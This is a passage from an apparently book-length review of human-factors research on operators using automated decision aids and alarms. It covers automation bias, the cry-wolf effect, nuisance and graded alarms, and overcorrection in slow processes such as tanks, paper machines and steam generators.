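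Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe a study in which Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots in icing conditions an aid that identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane. For some pilots, it also recommended what to do. Pilots responded correctly more often with correct advice than with no aid, but less often with wrong advice, mainly because they followed it even though the way the aircraft felt contradicted it. Wrong advice reduced correct responses more when the aid also recommended an action.

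Manzey and colleagues ran experiments on a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system normally runs by itself. When a fault occurs, a master alarm comes on, and the operator has to find the cause and order the right repair. Each tank level, flow and history graph stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, and then it shows for ten seconds, so checking takes some effort. The computer records which ones each person opened.

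The first experiment had 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. One group diagnosed the faults by hand. The other three had an aid that named the fault, and each group's version handled a different amount of the repair. The researchers warned these students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly in a row and got the next one wrong.

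On that fault, 18 of the 42 students with an aid ordered the wrong repair. Of the 14 without an aid, 13 got it right. The amount of automation made no significant difference to this error. But in the hardest cases, where students had to intervene in the system to confirm a diagnosis, those with the most automated aid were more likely to skip that step.

Of the 18 participants who followed the wrong diagnosis in the 2012 experiment, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. The other 7 had skipped a necessary reading. By contrast, in two earlier studies with a similar simulator, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and few of them had checked everything they needed to.

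### Looking without seeing

The click records may help explain those 11. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because something didn't fit, while those who missed it spent about as long per reading as they had when the aid was right.

To find out why, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students and the most automated version of the aid. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had checked and what those readings had shown. This time only 11 students followed the aid. Six of them had not checked everything. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but couldn't give a clear reason for following it. Of the 77 students who rejected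 the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

The researchers conclude that these students had looked at the readings without taking them in. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from four people. Three of them remembered the normal nitrogen flow they would have seen if the aid's diagnosis had been right, but the actual flow was much lower. They may never have noticed the low value, or they may have noticed it and then misremembered it after deciding that the aid was correct. Questions asked after the decision can't fully tell us which happened.

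In either case, the reading had no effect on the decision. A record of which displays an operator opened is therefore poor evidence of which ones they used. Records of eye movements can have the same problem. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) found that pilots in a simulator looked at the indicator showing which mode the autopilot was in and still made mistakes about the mode.

### Too little trust or too much?

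The dot experiments suggest that people give aids too little weight, while the life-support experiments seem to suggest that people give them too much. Part of the difference comes from which trials the researchers count. The dot experiments count every trial, including the many on which the person wrongly overrules a correct aid. The commission errors in the life-support experiments come from a single fault, chosen because the aid was wrong, so they can only show too much trust.

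People can also make commission errors without weighting the evidence badly. In the dot task, a person with ideal weights would still go along with about 62% of the aid's mistakes, because the image is rarely clear enough to justify overruling an aid that is right 93% of the time. The life-support readings, by contrast, unequivocally contradicted the wrong diagnosis, so a student who had read them properly should have given the aid's diagnosis no further weight.

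The students who skipped a check are harder to judge. They had ignored an instruction, but the aid had been right 18 times in a row, while students working by hand were right about 91% of the time. Following the aid without checking was reasonable unless a wrong repair would have serious consequences. The students who opened all the readings had done the work of checking but gained nothing from it.

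### What people learn from a failure

The second life-support experiment also tested whether seeing an aid fail changes how people use it. The aid gave all the students a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, and it also gave half of them one at the very start. Of the 44 students who had seen the early failure, 2 followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

Students were no more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis after a longer run of correct ones. Among those who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after twenty. The researchers had expected a good record to make people gradually more careless. The difference went the other way, though it was not statistically significant. A session of a few hours may be too short to show the expected effect, and Manzey and colleagues point out that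 in real work such habits develop over months and years.

After the early failure, the students' trust ratings dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses from the aid to recover. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned. Over the session, they opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% among students who had not seen the aid fail.

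## Why do operators come to discount early warnings?

In the life-support experiments, students checked the aid's diagnoses more carefully after seeing it fail once. Operators of real plants may hear false alarms every day, and some operators begin to respond slowly or not at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. It is a particular problem for early-warning displays, which tend to be less certain, because hesitating uses up the lead time they are meant to provide.

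### Slower responses to less reliable alarms

In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) measured how quickly people respond to warnings with different positive predictive values. Participants did a background tracking task while an automatic detector issued warnings. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and quick responses to warnings, so the two tasks competed for their attention.

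*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes an experiment in which people responded quickly when most warnings were real and mostly slowly when few were. In between, their response times split into a quick cluster and a slow one. Quick responses predominated when at least 39% of warnings were real, and slow ones predominated at 25%, the lowest value tested.

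Getty and colleagues concluded that these strategies were close to the best possible for the rewards offered. Suppose, for example, that a person loses 1 point by dropping the other task immediately and 3 points by responding late to a real danger. Responding immediately is then worthwhile only if more than a third of warnings are real. A person who understands this will respond quickly when 39% of warnings are real and slowly when 25% are, without having become careless.

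People are less sensible when they have to choose between obeying an alarm and ignoring it. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) with alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants responded to some alarms and ignored others, and they ignored more of them as the alarms became less reliable. This pattern, called probability matching, makes people less accurate when nothing distinguishes real alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are real, someone who obeys every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who obeys a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

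Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of alarms. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system checked each container of product for faults, and the students decided whether to send it for rework while also doing mental arithmetic to order chemicals. In every group, the system flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones. The groups differed only in how common faulty containers were, so the share of alarms that were real ranged from 10% to 90%. Students practised with feedback and then saw the alarm's exact record.

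In the second half of the session, students responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were real, and to nearly all of them when 70% or 90% were real. In the three groups where half or fewer of the alarms were real, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of alarms, another 16 responded to only some, and three responded to practically all of them.

Students gained 2 points for a right decision and lost 2 for a wrong one, whether the error was a miss or a needless rework. Under this scoring, the best strategy is to ignore every alarm when fewer than half are real, so students who did this were scoring well. If a miss had done 50 times as much harm as a needless intervention, as in the heater example, the best strategy would have been to respond to every alarm even when only 10% were real. The experiment therefore shows that people readily ignore unreliable alarms when a miss is penalized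 no more than a needless rework, but it is weaker evidence about what they do when misses are dangerous.

### Do false alarms also make people distrust silence?

In theory, many false alarms should reduce compliance, because they give an operator reason to doubt the next alarm. Missed faults should reduce reliance, because the operator then has reason to keep watching the gauges while the alarm is silent. Meyer drew this distinction from the experiment on worthless warnings, and it implies that false alarms alone should not affect reliance.

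Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. After practice, they completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which included a failure. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

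The false alarms had a large effect on compliance. When a real alarm sounded, students with the false-alarm-prone system took 1.69 seconds to respond, while those with the perfect alarm took 0.41 seconds. The students who had experienced false alarms still agreed with 93% of the real ones, so they were probably checking the gauge before answering. Students whose alarm missed failures responded in 0.37 seconds when it did sound, so the misses had not reduced their compliance.

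The false alarms also seemed to reduce reliance. This group's alarm never missed a failure, so the students could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet before any alarm, they tracked the target significantly worse than students with the perfect alarm, which suggests they were looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues propose that false alarms are so noticeable that they damage trust in the whole system, or that frequent alerts are disruptive. They also suggest that students looked at the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alarm.

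That last explanation deserves more weight than the others because the false-alarm-prone system sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. A student who looked at the gauge in the first few seconds might have trusted the silence and been preparing for an alarm that was very likely to come. The researchers found the same poor tracking in trials where the alarm never sounded, but the students couldn't have known in advance which trials those would be.

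In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues found no spillover from false alarms to how people respond when there is no alarm. In the three groups where the absence of an alarm was correct at least 86% of the time, every student left the unflagged containers alone, even though only 10% to 50% of alarms were real, depending on the group. They cite other studies that found a spillover and some that didn't.

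Designers usually add false alarms by lowering the alarm's threshold, which also reduces misses. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, studied this tradeoff with student pilots, who did a tracking task while watching for traffic conflicts. The basic on-off alert produced 10 misses and 10 false alarms per session of 80 aircraft in one experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the next. Pilots complied less with the alerts that gave more false alarms, but their tracking improved, presumably because they could ignore the traffic display while the alert was silent. Because about half of the aircraft were real conflicts, the share of alerts that were real fell only from 78% to 72%. A similar change of threshold for a rare fault could reduce compliance far more.

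The combined evidence supports the view that the two effects are roughly separate. In a meta-analysis, Schuler found that people complied with alarms without checking more often as the share of real alarms rose, and relied on silence without checking more often as silence became more trustworthy. False alarms may reduce reliance somewhat, but Dixon's experiment can't show by how much.

### What changes when operators can check

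The students in the first chemical-plant experiment couldn't tell a real alarm from a false one. In the next experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 new students open an image that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which the students couldn't order chemicals.

The cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared. Students most often checked when between 10% and 70% of alarms were real, and they mostly obeyed without checking only when 90% were real. In the two groups with the least reliable alarms, only two students ignored more than half of them. Students made the right decision 98% of the time when 10% of alarms were real, but 87% of the time when 90% were, because they checked the more reliable alarms less often.

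Checking alarms reduced the number of orders students completed. In the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were real, students completed an average of about 61 orders in each half of the session, compared with 75 in the first experiment. At 1.5 points an order, they lost about 21 points. The group with the worst alarms had about 42 to judge in each half. Ignoring them all would have been right 90% of the time, so checking gained three or four correct decisions, worth about 13 points. This rough comparison between different groups of students suggests that they checked the worst alarms more than the rewards justified. In a real plant, checking that often would be sensible because a miss usually does much more harm than a needless intervention.

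Students also kept checking alarms when checking became harder. In a third experiment, a full check took about 14 seconds, and only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms. A heavier workload had more effect. In a fourth experiment, another 60 students had to exchange coolant between tanks on top of the other two tasks. When 10% of alarms were real, students ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. When 30% were real, checking was still the most common response.

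Workload also affected how often students checked when the alarm was silent. With two tasks, they checked almost none of the silent cases when 98% of them were truly free of faults, but about 40% when that figure fell to 93%. With three tasks, the same fall raised the share they checked to only about 9%. Busy operators may therefore be slower to notice that an alarm has started missing faults, as well as more likely to ignore it when it sounds.

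These results depend on a check that always reveals the truth, and Manzey and colleagues say they don't know how conclusive a check must be to have the same effect. For the mixing tank, sending someone to inspect the heater might be enough, but an early look at the outlet gauge would not be.

### Air traffic controllers and conflict alerts

Air traffic controllers hear many false alerts, and investigators have partly blamed the cry-wolf effect for some aircraft collisions. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for the effect in records of 495 alerts from actual operations, each warning that two aircraft might come too close. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58%.

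Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they left more real ones unanswered or responded more slowly. Instead, controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a companion paper on five facilities, reports that aircraft did not lose their required separation more often where false alerts were more common.

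An unanswered alert can mean that the controller has already dealt with the problem. In *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) found that controllers made no response to most of the alerts examined, and that many alerts were too brief for controllers to have been reacting to them. Counting these alerts as ignored warnings would greatly overestimate the cry-wolf effect.

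Controllers are also well placed to judge an alert because they watch the aircraft on radar all the time. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) describes an upper airspace in West Africa where controllers also use route and altitude monitoring to anticipate conflicts. The system there recorded 315 short-term conflict alerts in 11 months, or about one a day. At that rate, a false alert is a smaller interruption than it would be in a control room with hundreds of alarms a shift.

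The air traffic results mostly agree with the laboratory findings, although they seem to contradict them. If 28% to 58% of alerts were false, then 42% to 72% were real. Getty's participants responded quickly throughout that range and slowed down only when the share of real warnings fell to 25%. The controllers' good record therefore doesn't show that operators would respond well to an alarm for a rare fault, such as the tank's flow-mismatch light, where only one warning in twelve is real.

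### Correct alarms that need no action

Operators can also come to ignore accurate alarms. If technicians shut down a pump for maintenance, the low-flow alarm will correctly sound, but nobody has to act on it. Engineers call this a nuisance alarm. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2025) defines false alarms by whether the event happened and nuisance alarms by how useful the information is to the operator. Common causes of nuisance alarms are closely linked equipment, where one fault sets off several alarms, and readings that fluctuate around an alarm limit.

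Operators can come to discount alarms that are usually correct if many of them are nuisance alarms, which need no response. Suppose 60 of 100 alarms correctly report an abnormal condition, but 45 of those 60 concern planned work or a fault that the operator is already fixing. The positive predictive value is 60%, but the operator learns that only 15 alarms in 100 need a response and is likely to discount the next one. Making the sensor more accurate would not help much, because it was already right about those 45. Suppressing alarms during planned work, or grouping alarms that have the same cause, would help more.

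Alarms can also become a nuisance when the operator has already seen the problem coming. Herdt and colleagues tried to make such alarms less intrusive by tracking people's eyes. In their experiment, 24 engineering students monitored a simulated plant while controlling the level in a water tank. If a student had looked at a reading at least twice in the few seconds before its alarm, and the reading met a further condition such as being close to its limit, the system muted the alarm and showed it less prominently. Students preferred these quieter alarms but did not control the tank significantly better with them. Looking at a reading also doesn't prove that someone has understood it, as the life-support experiments showed.

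### Warnings that come before any symptoms

Designers can make an alarm sound earlier by accepting weaker evidence or predicting further ahead. Wickens and Colcombe point out that the cockpit traffic display looks further into the future than the emergency collision-avoidance system that airliners already carry. This gives the pilot more time, but it also gives aircraft more time to change course, so more of the predicted conflicts never happen.

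The extra lead time also makes a real warning harder to confirm, because the operator may check before any symptoms have appeared. Suppose the mixing tank's operator regards a heater alarm as real only if the outlet gauge reads at least 5 °C above normal. If the heater is stuck, the operator will confirm the alarm only 9% of the time when checking after two minutes, 36% after ten minutes, and 93% after an hour.

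An operator who always checks after two minutes would therefore mistake about nine in ten *real* alarms for false ones. A successful response can also make a real alarm look false. If the operator shuts off the heater at once, the outlet never gets hot, so the gauge never shows that the action was necessary. Early warnings can therefore seem less reliable than they are, and the better the operator responds to them, the less evidence there may be that they were correct.

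Participants in most of the experiments didn't face this problem. Dixon's participants saw a green or red flash after every trial, showing whether they had been right. Manzey's participants received feedback during practice and then a summary of the alarm's true record. An operator who has to infer an alarm's reliability from the gauges could easily end up with a lower estimate than these participants did, although none of the experiments tested that.

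Air traffic records hint that controllers doubt alerts when they can't easily see the evidence for themselves. When a conflict was hard to visualise from the aircraft's paths, controllers complied less with the alert and relied more on the system when it was silent. Alerts are most informative in these cases, because the controller is least likely to see the conflict unaided. But harder conflicts may differ from easy ones in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the missing visible evidence caused the doubt.

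Sounding the alarm later would avoid some of these doubts, but it can make the alarm redundant. When a car's collision warning sounds late, a driver who is watching the road may already be braking and will then regard it as a nuisance. A distracted driver, however, needs the warning as early as possible. No single warning time suits both drivers, and the system usually can't detect whether the driver is distracted.

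An operator who responds slowly to an early warning doesn't necessarily distrust it. Wickens and Colcombe note that information about a possible conflict improves as the aircraft approach each other, so a pilot with time to spare may judge the conflict more accurately by waiting.

### Alarms that show how likely a fault is

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, so it sounds the same when a fault is barely possible as when one is nearly certain. In *Likelihood alarm displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed a graded alarm that tells the operator how likely the fault is. Participants did a tracking task while watching four numbers for signs of a fault, and the alarm indicated the likelihood with either colours or a synthetic voice. The researchers concluded that such alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks and don't necessarily add to the demands on it.

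Later results are mixed. Wickens and Colcombe report that the graded alarms in the 1988 study improved performance on the monitoring task when tracking was hard, but did not improve tracking. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) in which graded alarms significantly improved decisions when people had no other source of information.

Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from a graded alert, which used red for a conflict and amber for a possible one, or the spoken equivalents. In the first experiment, 12 student pilots responded faster with the graded alert when the tracking was easy, but more slowly when it was hard. The design of the alert may partly explain this result. The pilots had little to gain from the extra level, because 81% of the top-level alerts in that experiment were real, hardly more than the 78% for the ordinary alert, and the amber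 alerts were real about half the time.

A graded alarm should help more when its levels differ widely in reliability. The hypothetical example below compares three alarms over 1,000 cases, 100 of which are faults. All three use the same detector, with a d′ of 2. The sensitive alarm catches 90 faults, but only 30% of its alarms are real. The strict alarm catches 52, and about 70% of its alarms are real. The graded alarm shows red where the strict alarm would sound, and amber where only the sensitive one would. About 17% of the amber alerts are real. Suppose that operators can't check whether an alarm is real, and that they behave roughly as the students did in the first chemical-plant experiment. When 70% of alarms are real, they respond to every one. Otherwise, the percentage they respond to matches the percentage that are real.

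| Alarm | Faults it signals | Faults the operator acts on | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 90 | 27 | 64 |
| Strict | 52 | 52 | 23 |
| Graded | 90 | 58 | 55 |

With these assumptions, the sensitive and graded alarms signal the most faults, but operators with the sensitive alarm act on the fewest. Most of the improvement comes from raising the threshold. Adding an amber level catches 6 more faults but leads to 32 more needless interventions, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than about five times as bad as a needless intervention. If a miss is 50 times as bad, operators should respond to every alert from the sensitive alarm, and the best remedy might be to instruct them to do so. Manzey and colleagues recommend clear and binding orders of this kind for high-risk work where operators cannot check the alerts, and note that airline pilots already have them for collision-avoidance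 alerts.

Telling people how reliable an alarm is overall may help less than grading each alert. When Schuler told participants the overall reliability, they adapted their behaviour only slightly faster than participants who had to learn it from experience.

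## What does delay do to the judgement of people who run slow systems?

Operators who discount early warnings have to work from lagging displays. So does anyone who adjusts a slow process by hand, because the gauge takes time to show whether an adjustment has worked. *Feedback Delays and Control in Complex Dynamic Systems* (Brehmer, 1989) notes that the effects of some actions in industrial processes may not be apparent until hours later. The typical mistake is to make a correction, see too little change, and make another. When both corrections take effect, the process overshoots its target.

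### Correcting the same gap twice

Suppose the outlet of the mixing tank, which has a time constant of 20 minutes, is at 50 °C. The operator sets the incoming temperature by hand and wants the outlet at 60 °C. The operator immediately chooses the correct setting, 60 °C, but then reads the outlet gauge every ten minutes and changes the setting by the difference between the reading and 60 °C.

| Minute | Outlet gauge | New setting for the incoming liquid | Outlet if the setting had stayed at 60 °C |
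|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 °C | 60.0 °C | 50.0 °C |
| 10 | 53.9 °C | 66.1 °C | 53.9 °C |
| 20 | 58.7 °C | 67.4 °C | 56.3 °C |
| 30 | 62.1 °C | 65.2 °C | 57.8 °C |
| 40 | 63.3 °C | 61.9 °C | 58.6 °C |
| 50 | 62.8 °C | 59.1 °C | 59.2 °C |
| 60 | 61.3 °C | 57.8 °C | 59.5 °C |

At minute 10 the outlet is 6.1 °C below its target. The first setting would have closed that gap if the operator had waited, but the operator raises the setting to correct for the same 6.1 °C again. By minute 30 the outlet has passed its target, and it keeps climbing because the incoming liquid is still hotter than 60 °C. The operator then cuts the setting too far, and the outlet drops to about 59 °C around minute 90 before the swings die away.

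The reading at minute 20 is especially misleading because the extra heat seems to be working. The extra heat could have worked if the operator had planned when to remove it. A setting of 75.4 °C for ten minutes, followed by 60 °C, would have brought the outlet to its target in ten minutes and kept it there.

The swings are much worse if the liquid first has to travel down a long pipe. Engineers call this delay dead time, and the display shows no response during it. If the dead time were ten minutes and the operator still corrected the remaining gap in the same way, the outlet temperature would swing between about 50 °C and 70 °C roughly every 100 minutes and never settle.

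### A night shift at a paper mill

Attwood (1969), in *The Interaction Between Human and Automatic Control*, recorded this pattern on a paper machine that had no automatic control. The machineman adjusts the weight of the paper with a valve that sets the flow of pulp. He learns the result about every half hour, when a reel is finished and someone weighs samples from it. A change to the valve typically takes 3 minutes to begin affecting the weight, which then responds with a time constant of about 20 minutes.

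One night the mill's schedule called for lighter paper, down from 22.9 to 21.3 pounds for a standard stack of sheets. At 22:05, just after a shift change, the new machineman closed the valve considerably. Paper from the reel that came off at 22:20 weighed 22.6 pounds, so he closed the valve further. With the typical delays, only about 45% of the effect of his first change would have shown by then.

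The next reel weighed exactly 21.3 pounds and he left the valve alone, but part of his second correction had not yet shown up in the weight. The reel after that weighed 20.2. He opened the valve, got 22.1, and closed it again. He kept adjusting the valve back and forth until about four in the morning, when it ended up where he had first set it.

### Water baths and a cold store

Researchers began studying slow processes fairly late. In *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task*, Bainbridge (1974) observed that most studies of human control dealt with pilots and car drivers. Crossman and Cooke's water bath study was an early exception. According to Attwood, the process had a time constant of 2 minutes, and people who controlled it by hand very easily made it oscillate in cycles of about 10 minutes.

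Attwood built a version with dead time as well. Tap water flowed through an electric kettle and then 18 feet of pipe into a stirred vessel with a thermometer. The dead time was roughly two minutes and the time constant about ten minutes. Participants adjusted the kettle's voltage to try to bring the water from one temperature to another, such as from 40 °C to 55 °C.

A typical good participant never got the temperature under control on the first attempt and needed 70 minutes on the second. On the third he overshot less but still didn't quite settle it. Attwood noticed that most people adjusted the voltage far too often and by too much. He therefore let a new group adjust it only once every five minutes, and most of them got the temperature under control on their first attempt. Another group had a chart recorder instead of the thermometer. Their first attempts were much better than those of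 all the other groups, and on later attempts many of them moved the control to the correct setting and waited.

Attwood published charts of individual participants rather than averages, so these comparisons are suggestive at best. But they fit how the tank works, since an operator who makes fewer corrections has fewer chances to correct the same gap twice.

Dietrich Dörner's cold-store task, described in *The Logic of Failure*, resembles taking over from automation. The automatic temperature control in a supermarket's cold store has failed, and participants have to hold the temperature steady by hand with a dial whose effects arrive late. Many reacted to the latest reading, which made the temperature swing up and down.

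### Late reports from a forest fire

The psychologist Berndt Brehmer studied delay with a simulated forest fire. The participant, acting as fire chief, watches the fire on a map and sends out units that fight it on their own once they arrive. In *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, Brehmer and Elg distinguish three delays that the chief can face. Dead time is the time before the units start to respond to an order. Time constants cover the time the units take to travel and fight the fire, which keeps spreading meanwhile. Information delay is the time between an effect and the chief learning of it.

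Brehmer ran the early studies in the 1980s, several with Allard. Brehmer and Nählinder's *Achieving what cannot be done* summarises the results. People coped with the time constants by learning to send many fire-fighting units as fast as possible, but they had considerable trouble with dead time and late reports. One possible reason is that participants can watch the units cross the map but have to infer the other delays. If reports take two minutes to arrive, for instance, "fighting fire" means the unit was fighting the fire two minutes ago. The fire may be out by now, in which case a chief who sends help wastes it.

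Even the success with time constants may not reflect much understanding. Brehmer and Nählinder gave ten students 28 fires each, including nearby fires that one unit could put out and distant ones that needed four. The students sent an average of 3.2 units to the nearby fires and 4.2 to the distant ones. They also moved most of their units out from the base before each fire began, which made the two kinds of fire more alike. When Brehmer and Nählinder stopped another 40 students from doing this, those students did not distinguish between the two kinds.

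Brehmer and Elg simplified the task further. Forty-six students decided only which one or two units to send at the start of each fire, and where to send them. The program showed them the right answer after every wrong one, but they did not improve significantly over 60 fires. They tended to send more than the minimum, a rule that Brehmer and Elg call "better safe than sorry".

A fast, massive response suits firefighting, where a spare unit seldom does harm, but not heating a tank, where extra heat makes the temperature overshoot. People who have learned to respond this way to one slow system could easily do badly on another.

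### How much do people count what is already on its way?

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, Sterman (1987) quantified how much people allow for actions that haven't yet taken effect. As an example of someone who doesn't allow for them at all, he describes a hungry diner who orders another meal each time the waiter passes because the first hasn't arrived.

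The experiment used the Beer Distribution Game, in which four people run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player fills incoming orders and places an order with the next firm up the chain. Beer takes at least four weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and a case owed to a customer costs $1. Customers buy four cases a week at first and eight from week 5, and this is the only change from outside.

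Sterman analysed the 11 games with reliable records, played by 44 students and executives. The teams' costs averaged ten times what they would have been if all four players had followed a simple ordering rule with the best settings. Stocks rose and fell in a cycle of about 21 weeks. Players ran out of beer and kept ordering, and by the middle of the game the average player owed as many as 35 cases. Then the beer arrived, and stocks peaked at an average of 40 cases. The factory's orders reached 32 cases a week, although customers never bought more than eight.

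Sterman found that a formula explained the players' orders fairly well:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on order)

Here α (alpha) is how strongly a player reacts to a shortfall, and β (beta) is the share of the beer on order that the player takes into account. A player with a β of 1 counts all of it and so never orders the same beer twice. The average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two thirds of the beer on order.

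The operator in the table behaves like a player with a β of 0. At minute 10, an operator with a β of 1 would see that the missing 6.1 °C was already on its way and leave the setting alone. One with a β of 0.34 would still add about 4 °C.

The game doesn't measure the effect of delay alone. Players also couldn't talk to each other, and the wait grew unpredictably longer when a supplier ran out of beer. But the simple rule used the same limited information, so these obstacles don't explain all of the extra cost. Most players blamed outside events for the swings that their own orders had caused.

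### How far does this apply to supervision?

Most of these tasks involve manual control. Attwood's participants and the paper-mill crew made every adjustment themselves, and Sterman's players placed every order. The firefighting task is closer to supervisory control, because the units work on their own once the chief gives them a destination.

Someone who supervises an automatic controller makes fewer adjustments, so they have fewer chances to overshoot but also get less practice. When they take over, they have to allow for the controller's recent actions, which may not have taken full effect yet. None of these experiments tested that directly.

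People could also learn the wrong lesson from watching automation. In the published discussion of Attwood's paper, an engineer, Bridge, described a paper-machine operator who changed the valve as little as possible until he saw a computer control it. After that, he made more and larger changes when he was in control himself. Making many adjustments can be safe for a computer that keeps track of its past ones, but may not be safe for a person who copies it without keeping track.

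### A gauge that first moves the wrong way

The problem is harder in the steam generators of nuclear plants. Operators have to keep the water level within limits, because the plant shuts down automatically, or "trips", if the level falls too low or, at moderate or high power, rises too high. *Operational Challenges To Feedwater / Steam Generator Water Level Control* (Thomas, Whaley and Federico, 2012) reports that nearly 40% of reactor trips in Westinghouse-designed plants between 1979 and 1985 were related to feedwater control. Many of these occurred while operators were controlling the feedwater by hand.

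The level depends on both the amount of water and the volume of steam bubbles in it. The usual gauge covers only a narrow band near the surface, and Control Global compares reading it to measuring the tip of an iceberg.

Suppose the level is a little low and the operator lets in more feedwater. This water is colder than the mixture it joins, so some bubbles collapse. The mixture shrinks and the indicated level falls, although the vessel now holds more water. Operators call this fall "shrink", and the level may take a minute or more to start rising. Reducing the feedwater causes the opposite effect, "swell".

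In a simplified example, the extra water raises the level by 1% of the gauge's range each minute, while the collapsing bubbles eventually lower it by 3%, with a time constant of one minute. The gauge then falls for just over a minute and takes almost three minutes to return to its starting point. An operator who responds to the fall by adding still more water makes the level fall further at first and rise higher later. Thomas and colleagues compare this to driving a car that first veers right when the driver steers left.

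Accurate flow meters would show straight away that the vessel is gaining water, but flow readings are least reliable at low power. Shrink is also worst then, because the feedwater is coldest when the turbine isn't running. At low power, therefore, the operator gets the least help from the early displays and the most misleading reading from the lagging one.

Automatic controllers have trouble with shrink too. At the Maanshan plant in Taiwan, engineers saw the water level in one unit rise and fall every seven minutes under automatic control at low power. A second gauge, which covered most of the water in the vessel, moved 1.5 to 2 minutes ahead of the usual one. Controllers didn't normally use it, because it was less accurate and its normal reading changed with power. But because it reacted earlier, adding its signal to the controller in the plant's other unit made the level there much steadier.

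### How skilled operators coped

In the 1980s, Roth and Woods studied how experienced operators controlled feedwater by hand during plant start-up. They observed the operators at work, interviewed them, and compared what they learned with a model of what the plant's systems had to do. Roth, O'Hara and colleagues summarise the findings in *Cognitive Task Analysis* (2020), a report for the NRC.

The start-up procedure listed clear, easy steps, such as starting the main feedwater pumps and slowly closing the auxiliary valves, but it did not explain why the steam generator's water level so often went out of bounds and tripped the plant. Roth and Woods found that shrink and swell made the level hard to predict, and that operators had no accurate readings of steam and feedwater flow at low power. Besides the feedwater operator, the reactor operator affected the level by changing how much heat entered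 the steam generator, and the turbine operator by changing how much steam left it.

To act in time, the feedwater operator had to know what the other two operators were doing and what they *intended* to do. The operators had developed ways of communicating, coordinating and handling the controls that reduced shrink and swell or compensated for them. For example, if the reactor operator announces a power increase, the feedwater operator can prepare for the swell before any instrument has moved. A colleague's stated plan therefore gives earlier warning than either flow meter could.

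The study shows why the task was hard and how skilled people handled it, but it did not measure how many trips each strategy prevented. Its results were used in training and new displays. They also contributed to efforts to automate feedwater control during start-up, which suggests that the industry did not expect skill alone to solve the problem.

### What practice improves

Practice helps up to a point. Attwood's participants generally did better with each attempt, and systems engineers did slightly better than the other participants. Many of the engineers used their first attempt to disturb the process and see how it reacted. In Brehmer and Nählinder's first experiment, students lost less forest after the first quarter of the session but then stopped improving.

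Attwood points out that a machineman has adjusted the weight of the paper hundreds if not thousands of times, yet one of them still spent a night repeatedly correcting it. Experience may be a poor way to learn that these corrections can cause the swings, because a machineman who keeps correcting never sees what would have happened if he had left the valve alone. He can easily conclude, as Sterman's players did, that the swings come from somewhere else.

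Experience can also lead operators to correct too little. Sanborn, another engineer in the discussion of Attwood's paper, said that computer control had improved a new pulp digester by eliminating overcorrection, perhaps due to the operators' inexperience. Experienced paper-machine crews, however, generally corrected too little. On the night that Attwood charted, the machineman on the earlier shift had left the valve untouched for three hours although the paper was running 0.3 pounds heavy. A third discussant thought that this man had learned how unreliable his readings were and expected any change to make things worse.

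Teaching operators about delays may help them more than experience alone. Attwood brought machine operators to the laboratory, showed them the water task, and explained how the delays worked. He judged that this helped them considerably, but he gives no before-and-after figures.

### Do people misunderstand the delay or lose track of their actions?

People might overshoot because they have no mental model of the delay, or because they have one but cannot keep track of the effects still to come from their earlier actions.

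Operators probably know that there is a delay. All the machinemen Attwood interviewed knew that a change to the valve took time to show, but none of them understood what kind of delay it was. A person who expects a pause and then the whole change at once will mistake the first changed reading for the final result. In the tank, this person would read 53.9 °C at minute 10 and conclude that the setting was too low.

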